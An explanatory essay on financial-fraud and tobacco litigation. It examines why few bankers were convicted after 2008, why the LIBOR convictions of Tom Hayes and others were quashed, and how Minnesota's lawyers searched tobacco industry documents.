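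Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Joseph Cassano, who had run the financial products arm of the insurer AIG, in May 2010. In February 2011 they dropped their investigation of Angelo Mozilo, the former head of the mortgage lender Countrywide. Mozilo had already agreed to pay $67.5 million to settle a civil fraud suit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting the allegations.

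Other countries jailed more people. The blog post *Bankers who went to Jail* (2018) reports that the Financial Times counted 46 bankers in prison or under house arrest, half of them from Iceland. Icelandic courts sentenced more than 30 people to a combined 99 years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iceland seeks closure 10 years after financial crash*. The most prominent were the chief executive and chairman of Kaupthing, a bank that collapsed in October 2008. A few weeks before the collapse, Kaupthing had announced that a Qatari investor had bought 5% of its shares. The bank had secretly financed the purchase, and the investor risked nothing, according to VoxEU. Like Enron's sale of the Brazilian power plant, the deal was easy to explain once somebody knew the hidden term. Iceland's official inquiry had full access to documents from the financial system and interviewed almost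 150 people (Gunnlaugsson, 2019).

Ireland jailed three senior bankers in 2016 for conspiring to defraud investors, as Reuters' *Ireland Jails Three Top Bankers Over 2008 Banking Meltdown* (2016) reports. In Britain, the Serious Fraud Office charged traders with rigging benchmark interest rates, according to Channel 4 News' *How many bankers were jailed for their part in the financial crisis?*.

### The emails of Cioffi and Tannin

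The two Bear Stearns funds borrowed heavily to invest in highly rated securities, many of them backed by mortgages. They held about $1.4 billion of investors' money in 2006 and collapsed in the summer of 2007. The Department of Justice's *Two Senior Managers of Failed Bear Stearns Hedge Funds Indicted* (2008) alleges that Cioffi and Tannin knew from March 2007 that the funds might fail, but told investors otherwise.

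The best-known evidence was an email that Tannin sent Cioffi in April 2007. He wrote that the subprime market looked "pretty damn ugly" and that, if the funds' internal modelling was anywhere close to accurate, they should close the funds now because there would never be a way to make money. A few days later, investors heard on a recorded conference call that there was "no basis for thinking this is one big disaster". The Associated Press attributed the remark to Cioffi, and the Los Angeles Times to Tannin.

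The contrast looks much like the one between Skilling's two statements about broadband. But Skilling had said that the opportunity was gone, while Tannin had said only what would follow if the modelling was right. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Tannin still believed the modelling when investors heard the reassurance. Tannin and his co-defendant, Ralph Cioffi, told associates that they had discussed it in the meantime and decided Tannin was overreacting, according to the ABA Journal's *Will Prosecutors Get Help From ‘Toast’ E-Mail by Bear Stearns Manager?*. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Bear Stearns hedge fund managers acquitted* quoted Tannin's line about never making money but left out the "if" that came before it.

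At the trial, the defence showed jurors more of the correspondence. Gryphon argues in *Jury Rejects Prosecutor's Rigged Game* that this correspondence showed two managers reassessing a changing market from day to day. One juror, Aram Hong, thought the managers had wavered between closing the funds and treating the fall in prices as a chance to buy. A defence expert also explained the credit models to the jury and argued that the managers could reasonably have expected a profit.

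Other evidence depended less on the managers' moods. Prosecutors said Cioffi told investors that withdrawals due at the end of June came to only a couple of million dollars, although he knew of requests for about $47 million. Tannin had said he was adding his own money to the funds, but never did. Cioffi had moved $2 million of his roughly $6 million stake out of one fund. Hong pointed out that this money went into another Bear Stearns fund that Cioffi managed, not into his bank account, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Loses Bear Fraud Case Against Ralph Cioffi, Matthew Tannin*.

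The jury never saw a potentially important email that Tannin wrote in November 2006, in an account he used as a diary, about his fear that the fund would expose investors to "blow up risk". Judge Frederic Block excluded it because the search warrant had covered every email in the account instead of only those about the alleged fraud. *District Court Suppresses Contents of E-Mail Account in Bear Stearns Trial*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, agrees that the warrant was probably too broad but argues that the jury should have seen the email because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith.

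Prosecutors may also have missed a simpler argument. *Some Misses on the Bear Stearns Acquittals* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009) reports that the financial journalist William Cohan said they should have stressed a memo showing that about 60% of a fund's assets were in subprime mortgages, when investors had been told 6%. Jurors could have compared the two numbers without studying credit models, unless the gap came from different ways of counting subprime loans held inside other securities.

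After a month-long trial, the jury took eight or nine hours to acquit both men on all counts. That is quick for such a case, and it doesn't suggest that jurors were confused by the detail. Several said the evidence was weak, and one said she would invest with the two men if she had the money, according to *No case, no conviction* (Jagow, 2009). John Hueston, the former Enron prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that jurors may realise a random email does not capture a manager's ongoing frame of mind. The law professor John Coffee said such emails needed support from cooperating witnesses or wiretaps. Here the prosecutors had no cooperating witness like Fastow or Glisan.

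As at the Enron trial, the prosecution offered short extracts and the defence answered with the longer record. This time the longer record changed the apparent meaning of the main extract. A judge who distrusted the defence's evidence because of its length would have been more likely to convict, perhaps wrongly.

In 2012, Cioffi and Tannin settled the SEC's civil case for a total of $1.05 million and accepted temporary bans from the industry, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Ralph R. Cioffi and Matthew M. Tannin* (2012).

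Claims Journal (2009) reported that legal experts predicted the acquittals would make prosecutors rethink other cases, possibly including ones against executives of Countrywide and AIG. A former federal prosecutor told Eisinger that the verdict "put a chill" on investigations. Prosecutors decided not to charge Cassano six months after the verdict, but the timing doesn't prove that the verdict caused their decision.

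### Whether there was a crime to prove

Some prosecutors told Eisinger that the crisis cases were complex to investigate and would have been extremely hard to explain to juries. Justice Department officials also stressed that intent was difficult to prove. Senior executives worked several levels above the people who assembled the securities, and other companies had often made the loans. An executive could also say that lawyers and auditors had given their approval, as Skilling and Lay had done.

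Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York who once led a securities fraud unit, was not convinced that executives' knowledge of the fraud was too hard to prove. In *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* (2014), he points out that the banks themselves were filing more and more reports of suspected mortgage fraud. If an executive had avoided asking why the securities still had triple-A ratings, a jury could treat that wilful blindness as knowledge. Prosecutors had used this doctrine before in cases about equally obscure accounting rules.

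Intent can be hard to prove even when the facts are simple. Tannin's email was short enough for any juror to follow. A colleague who had talked to him the week of the call might have been able to tell jurors whether he had changed his mind by then, which a clearer explanation of mortgage securities would not have shown.

Another explanation is that much of the conduct was reckless but legal. Marty Robins, a corporate lawyer, argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that terrible management is not a crime, and that companies had clearly disclosed many of the risks they took. If he was right, those companies had no false conclusion to defend, and their cases fail the first condition for an obfuscated argument. Rakoff replied that several federal laws already punish lies about the quality of mortgage securities, but he took no position on whether any particular executive had lied.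 He noted that the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used variants of "fraud" at least 157 times in its report, though that count is weak evidence about any individual. To test Robins's explanation, researchers would have to compare what each company knew about its loans with what it told buyers.

### Whether anyone looked

Before 2001, the FBI had more than 1,000 agents investigating financial fraud, according to Rakoff. After the September 11 attacks it moved many of them to counterterrorism, and by about 2007 only 120 agents were reviewing more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud. That is over 400 reports per agent, too many to investigate thoroughly even if every fraud had been simple.

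The Justice Department also spread the crisis cases among offices with little experience of complicated fraud. Its most experienced office, in Manhattan, was busy with insider trading cases, where investigators already had recordings and knew whom to charge. By 2014 that office had won 80 such cases and lost none. Complexity made the bank cases slow and uncertain, which gave prosecutors with easier cases a reason to neglect them. This is closer to attrition than to obfuscation, since more investigators would have helped.

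Eisinger also blames a fear of losing. In an interview with Marketplace (2017), he said that prosecuting individuals is risky and that losing a famous trial hurts a prosecutor's chances of a lucrative job. A former prosecutor told him that the staff of Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, avoided cases where they were certain of guilt but only 70% sure of winning. Breuer said his division had brought cases wherever there were cases to bring. Rakoff doubts that career motives kept prosecutors away from executives, because convicting somebody important makes a prosecutor's reputation.

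The Lehman Brothers investigation offers some evidence on whether complexity or lack of effort was the bigger obstacle. Five days before the bank filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, its chief financial officer, Ian Lowitt, announced that it had $42 billion in available cash. The law firm Jenner & Block later spent 14 months examining the collapse, with about 130 lawyers and some 40 million pages of documents. One lawyer found a chart that put $15 billion of that cash in the least accessible category, mostly because Lehman had pledged it to other banks.

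So someone had found the problem and could explain it in a sentence. Lowitt said he had not fully understood the issue when he spoke. Prosecutors could have tested this claim by questioning the people who managed the bank's cash, but three Lehman executives and a Federal Reserve official involved in that work told Eisinger that no federal official had interviewed them. The Manhattan prosecutors said they had devoted several people and ample resources to the case.

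### Settling with companies

Prosecutors also increasingly settled with companies instead of trying individuals. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company typically pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors put the criminal case on hold. The Justice Department reached 242 deferred prosecution and similar agreements between 2004 and 2012, compared with 26 in the previous 12 years, according to a count that ProPublica cites.

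Rakoff describes how settling with companies can protect executives. To convict individuals, prosecutors usually start with a junior participant, offer leniency for cooperation, and work upwards. If they aim to settle with the company, they often let it hire a law firm to conduct the investigation. Six months later the firm reports that people made mistakes and the company agrees to pay, but nobody has pressed a junior employee to testify against the boss.

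Officials also worried about the economic effects of charging a company. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of destroying Enron documents. The firm closed, tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Attorney General Eric Holder later told Congress that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy. As Rakoff points out, this is no reason to spare executives, since a bank can survive the prosecution of its managers.

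Both explanations predict few trials even when the wrongdoing is easy to understand, and the HSBC case is consistent with this. The bank had handled money for Mexican and Colombian drug cartels, and jurors could have understood that without learning about mortgage securities. In 2012 it paid almost $2 billion in fines and forfeited profits, and nobody went to prison.

### Two cases that prosecutors won

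The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many American mortgage lenders failed, led to more than 800 convictions, according to Rakoff. Courts can therefore deal with widespread financial fraud when enough people investigate it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the head of a savings and loan was usually much more directly involved with the bad loans than the head of a bank that bought mortgages from other companies.

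The Credit Suisse case involved the same kind of mortgage securities as the 2008 crisis. Traders must record their bonds at current market value. In 2007, some of Serageldin's traders avoided recording losses, and one got a friend at a small bank to supply a supposedly independent price that nearly matched the inflated one. That December, Serageldin saw a spreadsheet of the losses. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted he had joined the scheme instead of stopping it, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Ex-Credit Suisse CDO Chief Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*.

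Such bonds are hard to value, and estimates of the hidden losses ranged from $37 million to $540 million. But nobody needed an exact value to see that the traders had arranged a false quote. Credit Suisse itself reported Serageldin to prosecutors, and two of his subordinates pleaded guilty and cooperated. The case shows that prosecutors could win a conviction involving complicated products when insiders could identify the lie. It does not show how many similar lies stayed hidden because no insider came forward, though a former colleague of Serageldin's told Eisinger he had seen evidence of dozens.

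### Cases that leave no judgment

Court records include only the cases that somebody brings. Imagine two countries in which prosecutors investigate 100 bank executives and convict two. In the first, 50 of the executives lied, but 48 of them made arguments so obscure that nobody could find the false step. In the second, only the two convicted executives lied. The two countries' court records would look the same, because neither the innocent executives nor those whose obfuscated arguments succeeded would be taken to court.

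Prosecutors tend to drop the cases they can't simplify, so the cases that reach court are unusually easy to prove. The Manhattan office probably got its 80 wins partly because it chose not to bring harder cases. Anyone who studied only trials would therefore overestimate how often simplification works.

Records of the cases that prosecutors declined would help explain why so few executives were prosecuted. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission referred dozens of cases to prosecutors, and no indictments followed, according to *Why Corrupt Bankers Avoid Jail* (2017), a review of Eisinger's book on the subject. If the files became available, researchers could sort the cases by whether investigators found no false statement, found one but couldn't prove intent, lacked staff, or never understood the accounts. Only the last group would contain likely examples of obfuscation. Prosecutors might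 write that a case was too complex rather than admit they had neglected it, so researchers should also check whom the prosecutors interviewed and which documents they read.

Whistleblower files could show how often outsiders miss a flaw that an insider knows about. Where regulators had examined a company before the tip arrived, researchers could check whether those regulators had noticed the same problem. But the files would mostly cover problems that someone concealed, since nobody can report an error that everyone at the company has missed.

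A better approach would be to choose at random from all failed banks, including those no prosecutor had investigated, and give examiners the kind of access that Iceland's inquiry had. Examiners would still miss some errors, but researchers could estimate how many by planting known errors in copies of the accounts and counting how many the examiners found.

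## The LIBOR convictions and why they were quashed

American prosecutors brought few cases against senior bankers after 2008, but Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecuted 20 people between 2013 and 2019 for trying to influence benchmark interest rates. Its case was a simple story about greedy traders, and the first defendant to stand trial admitted asking for rates that suited him. The SFO won nine convictions, but by October 2026 the courts had quashed eight of them.

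### How LIBOR was set

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a daily estimate of what banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set interest on loans, and contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on it. In his judgment for the UK Supreme Court, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, Leggatt (2025) describes how the rate was calculated. Every morning, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow just before 11am, for each currency and length of loan. For major currencies, which had panels of 16 banks, Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight.

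The banks were answering a hypothetical question. A bank had usually not taken out the loan it was asked about that morning, so an employee called a submitter estimated the rate from recent borrowing, related markets and brokers' opinions. During the financial crisis there was often little trading on which to base an estimate. A submitter might honestly conclude that the rate was between 2.50% and 2.53%, but still had to enter a single figure.

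The same banks traded interest rate swaps. In a simple swap, one party pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays LIBOR, so a trader receiving LIBOR gains when it rises. In November 2005, Matthew Connolly, who supervised traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the bank's dollar submitter in London. He wanted one-month LIBOR to be higher because his traders were due to receive it on about $15 billion. The submitter, who had been expecting to enter 4.29%, entered 4.295% and replied, "we went in 295 for u".

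The other seven figures in the middle eight were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose by

0.005 ÷ 8 = 0.000625 percentage points

On $15 billion for one month, that is worth about $7,800, paid by whoever was on the other side of the swaps. Moving the published rate by a full hundredth of a percentage point would have been worth $125,000.

Dropping the extremes gave only limited protection. Suppose the lowest of the four top figures due to be dropped had been 4.31%. If the submitter had entered 4.40%, that figure would have been dropped, but the 4.31% would have moved into the middle eight in place of a 4.29%. The average would have risen by 0.0025 percentage points, worth about $31,000. Traders could move the rate further with help from other banks, or from brokers whose advice submitters relied on.

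### The case against Tom Hayes

Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo between 2006 and 2010, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. In 2012 he faced criminal charges in the United States. To avoid extradition, he agreed to cooperate with the SFO and plead guilty in England, and he gave many hours of interviews. He then withdrew from the agreement and pleaded not guilty. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors called him the "ringmaster" of a network of 25 traders and brokers, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Libor Trader Tom Hayes Wins Bid to Overturn Rigging Conviction*.

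Hayes did not dispute that he had asked for rates that would help his trading. He argued in his defence that he had only asked submitters to choose among figures that were all honest. In one interview he imagined a morning when a bank could borrow at several slightly different rates. If the submitter could choose between figures ending in 23 and 24, and Hayes wanted a low rate, he would ask for the 23. He said he had very rarely named a rate and had instead asked for a high or low one.

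A request for a low figure fits both sides' accounts, even though it looks bad. Hayes could have wanted a figure that the submitter believed or one that the submitter didn't.

The SFO charged Hayes with conspiracy to defraud, an offence so broad that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had called it an "indefensible anomaly". Prosecutors had to prove that he had agreed with others to procure false or misleading submissions. According to the indictment, the submissions were false or misleading because the conspirators intended them to help Hayes's trading and disregarded the "proper basis" for setting rates.

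Leggatt objected that the first reason was only a motive, and that a statement is "not rendered true or false by the motivation of the person who makes it". For example, an estate agent who values a house at £500,000 may want a large commission and still believe the valuation. In giving the second reason, prosecutors did not say what the proper basis was. Leggatt thought a clearer indictment might have prevented the later problems. As in the Jubilee Line trial, prosecutors had made a vague accusation that was hard to answer.

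### How the jury lost the main question

Before the trial, Mr Justice Cooke ruled that the official definition of LIBOR did not let a bank consider its own trading advantage. The Court of Appeal agreed, and even Leggatt later accepted that reading. But a submitter could break this rule and still believe the figure they entered. The SFO had also said expressly that it was not accusing Hayes of breaching a legal duty created by the definition.

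The prosecution's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Hayes asked for rates that would help his trading.
2. A rate chosen with that in mind is not the submitter's genuine opinion.
3. Hayes therefore agreed to procure false submissions.

Hayes admitted the first claim and denied the second. Cooke told the jury that the second was true as a matter of law. He said that a submission influenced at all by trading advantage was not a genuine assessment, even if the submitter would have entered the same figure anyway. That left the jury to decide only whether Hayes had been dishonest, as Cooke had said in a ruling during the trial.

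His directions also confused that remaining question. He used "honest assessment" or a similar phrase nine times to describe what the LIBOR definition required. Jurors might easily have concluded that anyone who sought something other than an "honest assessment" must be dishonest. Cooke also told them they could decide whether Hayes's belief in a range of acceptable answers was at all relevant to his honesty.

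The jury convicted Hayes on all eight counts in August 2015, after a 47-day trial. The judge sentenced him to 14 years, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Six brokers accused of conspiring with him stood trial separately and were acquitted.

### Ten years of appeals

Hayes's lawyers had found the error before the jury began deliberating. On 20 July 2015, his barrister, Neil Hawes, told the judge, Cooke, that the draft directions treated questions of fact as questions of law. The defence gave Cooke a marked-up version that would have fixed the problem, but he rejected every change except a trivial one.

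The Court of Appeal dismissed the same argument in a few paragraphs that December. It defended Cooke's directions again in 2017, when Jay Merchant, a former Barclays trader, appealed against his conviction.

Carlo Palombo, another Barclays trader, faced a similar charge over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. He also argued that submitters could choose from a range of equally valid rates. His lawyers obtained statements from people who had created EURIBOR, including Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of its rules. Bömcke said that if two rates were equally appropriate, a bank could choose either for commercial reasons without making a false submission. Palombo's first jury could not reach a verdict on him. A second jury convicted him by ten votes to two in March 2019, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in 2020.

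In 2023 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent both cases back to the Court of Appeal because an American court had reversed two similar convictions. The Court of Appeal upheld the English convictions the following year. It said five of its decisions had already treated the argument about the jury directions as bad.

It also gave a new reason to think that the LIBOR question had only one right answer. A bank with offers ranging from 2.50% to 2.53% would accept the cheapest, so it could not honestly submit 2.53%. Leggatt replied that submitters usually had no actual offers to compare. A submitter who knew only that the rate would fall in that range had no reason to assume it would be at the bottom.

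The five decisions are weaker support than they sound because they were not independent checks. In 2015 the Court of Appeal relied on its pre-trial ruling about what the LIBOR definition meant, and later judges relied on what their colleagues had said. None of them properly examined the step that Hawes had challenged.

### What the Supreme Court decided

On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. Leggatt wrote that whether an answer is genuine or honest is "never a matter of law", because it depends on what the person giving it believes. The jury could have inferred from Hayes's requests that he wanted submitters to enter figures they did not believe, but the judge had no right to tell jurors they must draw that inference. The directions in Palombo's case were less seriously flawed but contained the same basic error.

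The judgment did not find either man innocent. Leggatt wrote that a jury given correct directions would have had "ample evidence" to convict in each case. Much of the evidence against Hayes came from his own interviews with the SFO. But Leggatt could not say that a properly directed jury would have been bound to convict him.

Hayes had by then served five and a half years in prison, according to BusinessLIVE's *UK Supreme Court overturns ex-trader Hayes’ 2015 rate-rigging conviction* (2025). The Serious Fraud Office decided against a retrial, partly because both men had already served their sentences, according to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025).

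### Whether the submissions were false at all

The American case was against Connolly, who had sent the email about the $15 billion, and his colleague Gavin Black. At their trial in 2018, prosecutors argued that there was only one correct rate each day. "You borrow at the lowest rate," one told the jury. "There's no range." The jury convicted both men.

In January 2022 a federal appeals court rejected that theory because the trial evidence showed a range of rates. It held that a submission was not false if the bank could have requested, been offered and accepted a loan at that rate, whatever the motive behind the submission. The government had not shown that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. The court replaced the convictions with acquittals, and the American case against Hayes ended too.

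Under English law, whether a LIBOR submission is false depends on what the submitter believed, and Hayes's lawyers accepted this before the Supreme Court. Leggatt pointed out that under the American test, an inflated rate could never be false, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend to it above the market rate.

Three examples show how far apart the tests are. In each one, the bank could in fact have borrowed at the rate it submitted.

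| What the submitter does | Cooke's direction | American appeals court | UK Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks 4.28% and 4.30% equally good estimates, and enters 4.30% to help a trader | Not genuine | Not false | Not false if the jury accepts that 4.30% was a genuine estimate |
| Believes the rate is 4.29%, and enters 4.295% to help a trader | Not genuine | Not false | False |
| Considers a trader's position, but enters the same 4.29% as they would have anyway | Not genuine | Not false | For the jury, though Leggatt found it hard to see why it would be false |

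Three courts could therefore have disagreed about whether a submission was false even with the full facts about what the submitter did and why. A more thorough search of the banks' messages would not have settled the question.

### The other traders

In August 2025 the SFO said the convictions of five other former Barclays employees might also be unsafe. The five were Jonathan Mathew, Jay Merchant, Alex Pabon, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* reports that the commission found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. The Court of Appeal quashed all five convictions on 7 October 2026, and the SFO did not oppose the appeals.

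Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty in 2018. The SFO had considered his conviction safe and argued for a different outcome, according to Ridley's Reuters report, *Un tribunal londonien annule la condamnation pour manipulation des taux d'intérêt*. The court said it would give its reasons later. A guilty plea normally looks like reliable evidence because the defendant knows what he did, but a trader might also plead guilty because the courts have told him that conduct he admits is a crime. Of the nine people convicted, only Peter Johnson, who also pleaded guilty, still has a conviction, and the SFO regards it as safe.

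### Simple evidence on the wrong point

The Enron prosecutors had also turned a complicated case into a question about lying. But their simplest evidence concerned the disputed point, since jurors could compare what Skilling told employees with what he told investors. Hayes's requests were just as easy to understand, but they mainly proved something he admitted.

Evidence on the disputed point in a LIBOR case can be equally simple. The Deutsche Bank emails show what the submitter estimated before Connolly's request and what he entered after it. The submitter might have replied that he thought both figures reasonable, and a jury could have decided whether to believe him.

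Cooke could also have put a fair question to Hayes's jury in one sentence, by asking whether Hayes had agreed to get banks to submit rates that their submitters did not believe. His written directions ran to 35 pages, and the defence wanted to delete much of what they said about the definition of LIBOR. The verdict was unsafe because Cooke had decided the disputed step for the jury. In Barnes and Christiano's stricter debate format, the debaters would have argued about that step in the next round.

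The Supreme Court remarked that there was ample evidence on which a jury could convict Hayes, but such evidence is not proof of guilt, and without a retrial no jury will weigh it properly. The SFO has stressed this remark, which supports the view that the prosecution was sound and a legal mistake spoiled it. The acquittals of 11 of the 20 people prosecuted also support this view, because they show that juries were willing to reject the SFO's case. The jury had to find that Hayes had acted dishonestly by ordinary standards and must have realised it, but this finding is hard to rely on because the directions used "honest" in two senses.

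Nobody has therefore established that Hayes's defence met the first condition for an obfuscated argument, which is that the argument is false. The defence required jurors to understand how banks estimated a rate, which made it complicated but not dishonest. The error the Supreme Court identified was in the case against Hayes, and his barrister had pointed it out within days of seeing it.

Leaving such questions to juries may cause other problems. The lawyer Maia Cohen-Lask has asked in *New Law Journal* whether the judgment could have unintended consequences in complex fraud trials. Two juries might, for instance, reach different conclusions about how bankers understood the same definition. In 2012, Parliament created a specific offence of deliberately or recklessly making a false or misleading statement when setting a benchmark. But prosecutors must still prove that the statement was false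 or misleading, so for an estimate like LIBOR, a jury would have to decide what the submitter believed.

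## Tobacco litigation and the industry's internal documents

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in 1954, and forty years later the companies had still not paid any of them damages. The lawyers who ended this winning streak did so mainly by proving what the companies believed, although whether smoking causes lung cancer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The LIBOR cases were different because, under English law, whether a submission was false depended on what the submitter believed.

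### Keeping the question open

The first lawsuits followed studies in the early 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 most of the leading companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to fund research through a new committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research.

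Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), in *Decades of Deceit*, describe what the companies did after making that promise. All three represented Minnesota against the industry, so their account is partisan, but they quote the companies' papers at length. Industry lawyers chose some of the council's projects for their value in court or before Congress. According to a document from the cigarette maker Liggett, a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it and a "lawyers' special project" if he disliked it. The companies later claimed that the results of the special projects were confidential legal material. In 1974 a senior scientist at Lorillard told the company's president that the industry had selected its joint research for purposes such as public relations and litigation, not for specific scientific goals.

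A smoker who sued had to prove that smoking had caused his cancer, so a company could win without showing that cigarettes were safe, as long as the jury thought the question was still open. In *Lartigue*, tried in 1960, the jury found for the companies. The trial judge was sure that the jurors had simply found insufficient proof that smoking caused Lartigue's cancer. A plaintiff might need an expert and a stack of studies to answer a new doubt that a company had raised in one sentence.

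After the US surgeon general concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and warnings appeared on cigarette packets, the companies added a second defence. They argued that everybody knew the risks and that smokers had freely chosen to take them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had proved any risk. In 1998 Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified that everybody in the world believed smoking caused disease, but when a lawyer asked whether he believed it himself, he said he didn't know.

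### Making the other side spend its money

The companies also made lawsuits extremely expensive. They resisted even basic requests for documents until a judge ordered them to comply. They questioned plaintiffs at great length and took sworn testimony from dozens of minor witnesses around the country, often just before trial. They obtained confidentiality orders that stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they found, so each new plaintiff had to start from the beginning.

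In 1988 J. Michael Jordan, an outside lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, wrote in a memo that the company's aggressive approach made cases very burdensome for plaintiffs' lawyers, particularly those who worked alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he said the company had won not by spending all its own money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all his", according to SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo*.

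Two New Jersey cases show how this worked against a determined opponent. Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued in 1983 and died the next year. Her lawyers obtained the first important release of internal industry documents, and in 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award, and in 1992, after nine years of litigation, the family dropped the case without receiving anything.

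The same group of law firms represented the estate of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years before dying of lung cancer in 1982. In this case, *Haines*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found preliminary evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud, and rejected their claim that certain documents were confidential. He wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". In 1992 an appeals court set aside his decision on procedural grounds and removed him from the case because of such remarks. A week later, Sarokin stepped down from *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992) as well.

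After ten years of tobacco litigation, one of the firms asked to withdraw from *Haines* because of the cost. LexPlug's *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* explains that the court refused because a firm can't abandon a client over money if the client would be seriously harmed, for instance by being unable to find another lawyer. Other lawyers could see what happened to a firm that took on these cases, which helped the tobacco companies as repeat players.

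### The leak and the Minnesota lawsuit

In 1994, Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's internal documents. They showed that lawyers had encouraged research that kept the controversy over causation alive and suppressed research that might settle it. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to the documents. Many lawyers thought that plaintiffs now had all the documents they needed.

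Minnesota's lawyers, Roberta Walburn and Michael Ciresi, had spent about five years studying earlier tobacco cases in between other work. In the Minnesota Historical Society's *Transcript—Roberta Walburn* (2023), Walburn describes three ways their case differed from those. The plaintiffs would be the state and a health insurer, Blue Cross, seeking the cost of treating smokers. The lawyers would focus on the companies' conduct instead of the cigarette itself, and they would prove that conduct with the companies' own documents. Their firm would be paid only if it won, and some of its partners thought the case was a fool's errand.

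The state and Blue Cross sued in August 1994. The companies first offered only documents they had already released elsewhere. Brown & Williamson had previously produced 1,350 pages, and Philip Morris about 140,000. By the end of the case, Brown & Williamson had produced more than four million pages, Philip Morris more than six million, and the industry as a whole about 35 million.

### Finding the useful pages

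The tobacco companies produced so many documents that the important ones could easily have gone unnoticed. When the court expected only nine million pages, it calculated that five lawyers working 12 hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read them at a minute per page. At that rate, 35 million pages would take about 37 years.

But after *Cipollone*, the companies' lawyers had built indexes of the documents for their own use. R.J. Reynolds alone said it had spent $90 million on this. When Minnesota asked for the indexes, the companies first said they had none that the court's order covered, then argued that the indexes were confidential because lawyers had prepared them for litigation.

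Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick let the companies remove anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion of a document, but ordered them to hand over its number, date, author, recipients, title and type. He reasoned that a list of millions of documents would reveal little about legal strategy. The dispute lasted 16 months and took eight orders from the trial court. The companies appealed unsuccessfully as far as the US Supreme Court.

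A lawyer can use an index of this kind to look for everything a particular scientist sent to the legal department in 1964, though it doesn't identify which documents are damaging. One useful document could also lead to others by the same people. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, says the indexes were invaluable for choosing what to look for and for challenging claims of confidentiality.

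A team of senior lawyers still had to go through the documents one page at a time. Walburn described many of them as "pure junk", including thousands of pages about beetles that eat tobacco. The team copied only 1% or 2% of what arrived at the Minneapolis warehouse. Other states suing the industry then asked for this selection, known as the "Minnesota Select" set, instead of searching the documents themselves. Many plaintiffs could therefore use the results of one expensive search, which confidentiality orders had prevented in earlier cases.

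The search was affordable because so much money was at stake. The case settled for about $6.1 billion to the state over 25 years and $469 million to Blue Cross. No lawyer could have justified reading millions of pages to win the $400,000 that the Cipollone jury awarded.

### 230,000 documents withheld as confidential

The companies still withheld more than 230,000 documents under legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. They had to list each one, but the descriptions were often useless. R.J. Reynolds described a 1955 document titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies" only as a scientist's report that would help its lawyers to give advice.

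Privilege doesn't cover communications that help a client commit a crime or fraud. Fitzpatrick found enough preliminary evidence that the companies had used lawyers to hide what they knew about health risks, and gave them a chance to rebut it. Checking whether this exception applied to each document would have taken one person more than six years, at five minutes per document, so he divided the documents into categories by subject, such as scientific research and public statements. A court-appointed lawyer called a special master then examined random samples from the categories.

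When the companies learned which documents the special master had picked for his sample, they withdrew many of their privilege claims over them. He kept those documents in the sample because removing them would have made the remaining claims look more justified than they were. He recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, roughly one in six. Some had never been privileged because they contained science rather than legal advice.

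Sampling worked here because bad privilege claims were common. If one claim in six is bad, a random sample of 20 documents has about a 97% chance of including at least one bad claim. In Barnes and Christiano's argument with a single false step among 1,000, checking 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Fitzpatrick asked whether the companies had claimed so much privilege "simply to create more of a 'haystack' in which to hide their 'needles'". But the haystack consisted of thousands of separate privilege claims, which a court could test.

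The companies objected that judging documents by category violated their right to a fair process, and this method could expose a genuinely private letter that was put in the wrong category. Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to intervene, but said it was not ruling on whether the procedure was proper.

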